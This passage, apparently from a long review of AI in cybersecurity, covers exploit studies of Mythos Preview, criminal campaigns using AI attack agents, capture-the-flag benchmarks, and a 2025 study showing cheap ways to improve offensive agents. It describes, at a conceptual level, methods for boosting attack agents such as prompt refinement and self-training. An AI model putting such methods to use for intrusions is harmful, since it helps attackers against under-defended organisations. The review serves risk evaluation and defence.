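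His demand for a baseline still applies in part. Human experts have long built exploits from patches, and Xiao and colleagues compared the model's speed with past incidents instead of giving experts the same patches. In a 2020 analysis they cite, 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. The gain in speed is large even with a generous allowance for differences between the cases.

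Xiao and colleagues also conclude that someone without specialised expertise could now do this work. The experiment supports this less well, because specialists chose the targets and built the test environment. Anthropic says a real campaign still requires further work, including finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The Firefox test used the browser's script engine without the rest of the browser's protections. The Windows exploits work only if the intruder already has an account on the machine, so they belong to the post-breach stage.

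Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a critic who said that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. The technology writer Tom Quinn reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos Preview significantly better than earlier models but couldn't determine whether it could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated finding flaws from exploiting them. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Companies using it reported many more vulnerabilities, but they also had up to $100 million in free model use for the search. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four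 false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

### Attacks in the wild

Investigators have also published accounts of criminals and other intruders using AI. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a 2026 campaign in which a Chinese-speaking operator used a DeepSeek model as an autonomous attack agent. In a session from May, the agent looked for systems running a product with a known flaw, downloaded a public exploit and tried it. When the exploit failed, the agent compared ten product families and chose a more widely used one. It sampled about 100 of more than 25,000 installations in China and found three running vulnerable versions.

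Every autonomous attempt failed because the targets lacked settings that the exploits required. The confirmed harm came from operations that Unit 42 classes as manual, in which the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. AI may have contributed to those operations too. There were signs that the operator had used OpenAI's coding agent in folders for developing exploits, but the chat logs did not survive. DeepSeek's agent also started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the operator's tools, target lists and records to the investigators.

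Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only narrowly and says it did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. Weaker settings on a target might well have let the agent in, but they would also have let in a person running the same public exploit. The estimate of hundreds of hours seems high, since the agent checked software versions at roughly 40 addresses, a job that ordinary scanners already do quickly. The agent's ability to change targets by itself after a failure was new, but otherwise the campaign looks much like Rohlf's 2024 description of a model joining existing tools and exploits together.

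A case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) doesn't fit that description. According to the report, criminals planned to attack many targets using a zero-day in a popular system administration tool. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login but still required a valid username and password. It relied on a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of flaw that fuzzers usually miss because it doesn't cause a crash.

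Google had high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, based on the structure and content of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

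People planned the operation, and Google reported no victims. Google worked with the software's maintainers to fix the flaw and said that finding the exploit "may have prevented" its use. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' errors probably also hindered its use. In the same report, Google says that attackers most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, much as other people do.

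### Do defenders gain more?

Rohlf does not appear to have publicly revised his judgement of the 2024 studies. His claim that AI posed no danger to cybersecurity covered only the models of that time. In *The definition of cyber "defense"*, Rohlf (2025) argued that people discussing AI policy define defenders too narrowly, as those who watch for attacks on running systems. He would include the engineers who design software and test it before release. Chrome strongly supports his view because its developers can search their own code and repair it before anyone attacks.

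*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concerns companies that depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. Better tools for finding flaws help these companies only if someone writes a fix and they install it. Until they do, a published fix may help attackers more than it helps the companies. Experts surveyed by Potter, Guo and colleagues in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expected AI to keep favouring attackers, but by a gradually narrowing margin. The researchers also found that defenders made little use of AI to repair flaws and deploy the repairs.

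Rohlf argued that ordinary good defence is enough because its layers of protection work whatever tool the attacker uses. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks those layers could fail against attackers who adapt and operate at scale, as described in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

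In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) think defenders will probably gain the advantage eventually, especially where software is easy to patch, as in phones, browsers and large internet services. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems may not get fixes quickly enough. They think a few years of constant hacks are possible before things settle down. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin, who co-wrote the Epoch AI assessment, also expects finding flaws to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027, but thinks the ability to exploit flaws mostly favours attackers.

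## Capture-the-flag tests and the dynamic risk assessment of 2025

Forecasts about who will gain from AI depend partly on what the models can do, and evaluators have mostly measured this with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. Human hackers have competed at these tasks since the DEF CON conference of 1993. They suit automated testing because a program can check whether the agent has submitted the right flag. Unlike multiple-choice questions about security, they also require the agent to take several steps and use tools. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) wrote in *NYU CTF Bench* that the tasks had another advantage, because a model could attempt them repeatedly and learn from its successes. A year later, a group that included Xu studied this kind of learning as a risk.

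### Three sets of tasks

Much of this research uses three public collections of tasks. InterCode CTF is the easiest, and its creators needed an average of 3.5 minutes per task. For NYU CTF Bench, Shao and colleagues started with 568 tasks from a student-run competition and kept the 200 they could confirm still worked. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) chose recent tasks from four competitions and rated each by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

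| Collection | Tasks | Source | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF | 100 | PicoCTF | High school |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW, New York University's competition | University |
| Cybench | 40 | HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier, HKCert | Professional |

Zhang and colleagues thought that carefully chosen CTF tasks could serve as a proxy for real hacking, and some of their tasks involve vulnerabilities from real software. But old competition tasks have solutions online, which a model may have seen in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude 3 beat the median human score on tasks from the 2022 CSAW final but scored zero on those from 2023, which came after its training data ended.

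Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested on Cybench in 2024, solving 17.5% of the tasks with one attempt at each. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was tested on, in all ten trials, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

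Tests this easy can hide real differences between models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 looked close to Mythos Preview in early comparisons partly because both scored near the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. For its later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlighted tests of exploit development and tests involving real software such as Firefox.

### Attackers who improve their agents

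Xu's second paper on attack agents, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, came out in 2025. Boyi Wei and Benedikt Stroebl of Princeton wrote it with Xu and three others. It argues that most audits test an agent only as the evaluators built it, even though an attacker could keep improving the agent.

"Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents" compared seven earlier evaluations, including reports from OpenAI and Anthropic and a joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. Five of the seven allowed repeated attempts, with Anthropic allowing as many as 30. None let the agent rewrite its own instructions, change its scaffolding or train on its successes. The paper's criticism of these evaluations is therefore strongest where it concerns changes to the agent, since many evaluators already knew that a single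 attempt could mislead.

Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why hacking suits self-improvement. First, hackers often have a strong verifier, since they can check whether a password opens an account or a decrypted file is readable. An agent with such a signal can make many attempts and keep whatever works, as Naptime did with crashes. Second, criminals can afford a lot of computing for these attempts, because ransomware alone brings them an estimated billion dollars or more a year.

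However, an intruder can use the verifier to confirm that a break-in has worked, but not to find out whether the security team has noticed.

Much also depends on whether the attacker can start again. Someone taking apart a program on their own computer can restore it as often as they like. Wei and colleagues call this a non-stateful environment. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier actions. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block the attacker's address. An intruder can't reset a real company network the way researchers can reset virtual machines like those in the AutoAttacker experiment.

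### Five ways to improve an agent

The study tested five methods:

- In repeated sampling, the agent starts the task again from scratch until it succeeds or reaches a limit of *k* attempts.
- With more interaction rounds, each attempt lasts longer, so the agent can run more commands and react to more results.
- In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes advice for the next one.
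- In self-training, the attacker runs the agent on practice tasks that resemble the target, keeps the successful runs and trains the model further on them.
- In workflow refinement, the model proposes changes to how its scaffolding plans and uses tools, and the attacker tests each version on practice tasks.

Repeated sampling and prompt refinement require a target the attacker can reset. Self-training and workflow refinement happen before the attack, so they could also help against a target that allows only one attempt. More rounds can help against either kind of target, but the agent can't undo a bad step in a stateful environment.

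The scores are given as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent has made *n* runs and *c* of them succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. Its pass@1 is 3/12, or 0.25. For pass@4, there are 495 ways to choose four of the twelve runs, and 126 of those choices contain only failures. The result is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. The agent's score has tripled without any change to the agent.

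A benchmark score is the average over all tasks, so extra attempts raise it only through tasks that the agent solves some of the time. An agent that always solved half the tasks and never solved the others would score 0.5 with any number of attempts.

This formula assumes the attempts are independent, which isn't true when the model learns from each failure. For prompt refinement, Wei and colleagues instead counted the share of tasks solved by the *k*th attempt.

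### What $36 of computing bought

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with scaffolding from the NYU project. Wei and colleagues removed the tool that let the agent give up. They also dropped ten InterCode tasks that the agent could not have solved, mostly because their servers no longer existed. Of the other 90, they used 54 for practice and 36 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group.

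The original agent had a pass@1 of 0.58 on the 36 test tasks, with up to 20 rounds per attempt. The researchers then gave each method eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for the whole test set. Renting the chip for that long would have cost less than $36, or less than a dollar per task. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline. A 40% gain would raise pass@1 to about 0.81, or roughly 29 of the 36 tasks solved, compared with 21 before.

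Prompt refinement worked best. Eight hours allowed up to 33 plain attempts or 15 with prompt refinement, but the 15 were more effective. Learning from a failure took only one extra call to the model. Longer attempts also helped, but the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. On NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, Wei and colleagues tested only more attempts and more rounds. Scores rose there too, with diminishing returns.

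The self-training result is perhaps more surprising. One pass through the practice tasks produced just 33 successful runs. After training on those runs five times, the model beat the original on the test tasks however many attempts each was given. Training on them ten times raised its single-attempt score on the practice tasks further, but made its answers less varied. It was then more likely to fail in the same way each time, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

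Gains were smaller when the agent had only one attempt, as it would against a target that the attacker can't reset. Longer attempts helped only up to 40 rounds. Self-training used 7.1 of the eight hours, more than half of that on the training itself. Each new workflow took about two hours to create and test, which left time for only about three, and the results varied a lot between versions.

Even these smaller gains may be larger than a real attacker would see. The researchers simulated a stateful environment by counting only one attempt at the same CTF tasks, so nothing locked the agent out or raised an alarm. The practice tasks also came from the same competition as the test tasks. A real attacker would have to build a replica of the target from whatever they could learn about it, and the replica would rarely match as closely.

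### How much the 40% means

The largest gain comes from comparing one attempt by the original agent with several by the improved one. That comparison is fair for an attacker who can keep trying, but some of the gain would have come from running the original agent again. Prompt refinement outperformed plain repetition, and self-training improved single-attempt results. Both findings are better evidence that the agent itself improved.

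The test was also small and easy. Each of the 36 tasks counts for almost three percentage points. The confidence intervals reflect how much results varied between runs on these tasks, but not how they might change with different tasks. The tasks were puzzles for school students, and experienced people could often solve them in minutes. An agent that solves 29 of them is more reliable than one that solves 21, but may be no better at breaking into a company.

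Wei and colleagues also didn't compare the agent with human attackers or existing tools, so the 40% is a gain in capability and doesn't measure uplift. They argue that the methods don't require expert knowledge and so could help less sophisticated attackers. This is plausible for prompt refinement, which a program can do by itself. But self-training requires someone who can build practice tasks and train a model, although the group's published code would make that easier.

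They excluded web searches, stronger models and human advice because they thought outside help would make it hard to tell whether the model or the other source had created the risk. They also considered the law, since American courts may ask whether a developer should have foreseen a modification, and a vetoed Californian bill would have covered models that others had fine-tuned within a set computing budget. The exclusion makes the experiment better controlled, but the results probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

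They advise evaluators to raise the number of attempts and rounds until scores level off, and to show that this has happened. They also advise evaluators to separately assess targets that attackers can reset and targets they can't. This advice doesn't depend on the exact figure. It seems right to me as a minimum for any test meant to find the limit of an agent's abilities, since a score that is still rising mostly reflects how many attempts and rounds the evaluators allowed.

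### Later tests of the budget idea

The paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The same year, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it on CTF tasks, using Cybench to decide when to stop. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. The trained version was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

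Wallace and colleagues also briefly tried simpler fine-tuning and changes to the scaffolding, which helped very little. Their results differ from Princeton's probably because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain from inexpensive changes. The benefit of $36 of computing may depend heavily on how well the developer has already trained the model.

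In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer published a more direct test of spending, *Beyond Success Rate*. They ran current models on 39 Cybench tasks, three times each, with a spending limit of $2.10 per run, then worked out how many runs would have succeeded with a limit of $0.80.

| Model | Success within $0.80 | Success within $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
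| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

An evaluator who stopped at $0.80 would have underestimated Claude Opus 4.8 by almost 19 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 by less than three. This supports the advice to keep going until scores level off. However, the comparison only tests longer attempts and doesn't show what these models would gain from prompt refinement or self-training. Anthropic similarly reported that, when outside testers gave Mythos Preview harder tasks, its performance was still rising when it reached the testers' limit on the amount of text.

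Refusals, as well as spending, affected the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of the tasks in one set of runs, mostly because it refused the others, and 87.2% in a later set, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two dates. Whatever caused the increase, the lower score is a poor measure of the model's ability.

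They also gave models 31 questions about recorded intrusions to test defensive work. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score there only from 73.0% to 73.9%. It is too early to conclude from this that attackers generally gain more than defenders from extra computing. The questions came from one old public dataset, and GPT-5.5 could earn more than half the points without looking at any of the evidence.

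Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) also cited the Princeton study, in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, as evidence that fixed audits underestimate real risk. They repeated the 40% figure without mentioning that the figure compares one attempt with several. In their own experiments, they changed the target instead of the attacker, putting AI agents into practice networks to repair weaknesses and respond to intrusions while another agent attacked.

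The defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. In one network, the attacker went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. A smaller defending model did much worse in a company-like network, where it locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or practice networks, so independent tests would be useful. Still, the results suggest that an attacker's score on an undefended target can be a poor guide to how it will do against a defended one.

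### From test scores to risk

Even a perfect measurement of an agent's abilities would leave out much of what determines risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, divide risk assessment into what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen, and how much harm it would do. A CTF score helps assess the first and, in part, the second. Whether criminals adopt a tool also depends on whether it saves them money, reaches more victims, requires less skill or avoids detection.

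Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. Language models could write convincing emails by early 2023, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing that year. Another count of phishing fell sharply after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held criminals back. They acknowledge that the figures can't rule out slower adoption. The figures also cover only about the first two years of widespread use.

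They also wrote 100 realistic requests for help with small steps in an attack. Three leading models answered at least 90% of them, and the best was right 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate, because the help mainly sped up known techniques and the user still needed technical knowledge. Their rating applies to the chatbots of the time, and they warned that more automated tools could change it.

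Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that capability tests could still give early warning, and that attackers may build better scaffolding than an evaluator's. Wei and colleagues agree about scaffolding, and their cost figures also help with one of the questions about adoption. But neither a test score nor a computing bill shows how much the same job would cost with existing tools.

Google DeepMind tried to put that comparison at the centre of its assessments. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) divide an attack into seven stages, from gathering information to achieving the final goal. They use records of real attacks and experts' estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers. On this view, AI matters most when it greatly reduces what one of these stages requires, while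 speeding up a stage that was already easy changes little.

To test the idea, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished CTF tasks chosen to match the bottlenecks. It solved 11, but only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection and hiding an attack's origin, but about 6% on tasks about exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that evaluators had paid too little attention to evasion and to keeping access after a break-in. AutoAttacker's unprotected test network could not measure these abilities.

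The framework specifies the right comparison, but the published results for Gemini are mostly success rates, and estimating an attacker's savings from them still takes considerable judgement. Gemini was also limited to 30 commands per task. By the Princeton study's standard, Rodriguez and colleagues would have needed to raise that limit until the scores stopped improving before treating 11 out of 50 as the model's maximum score.
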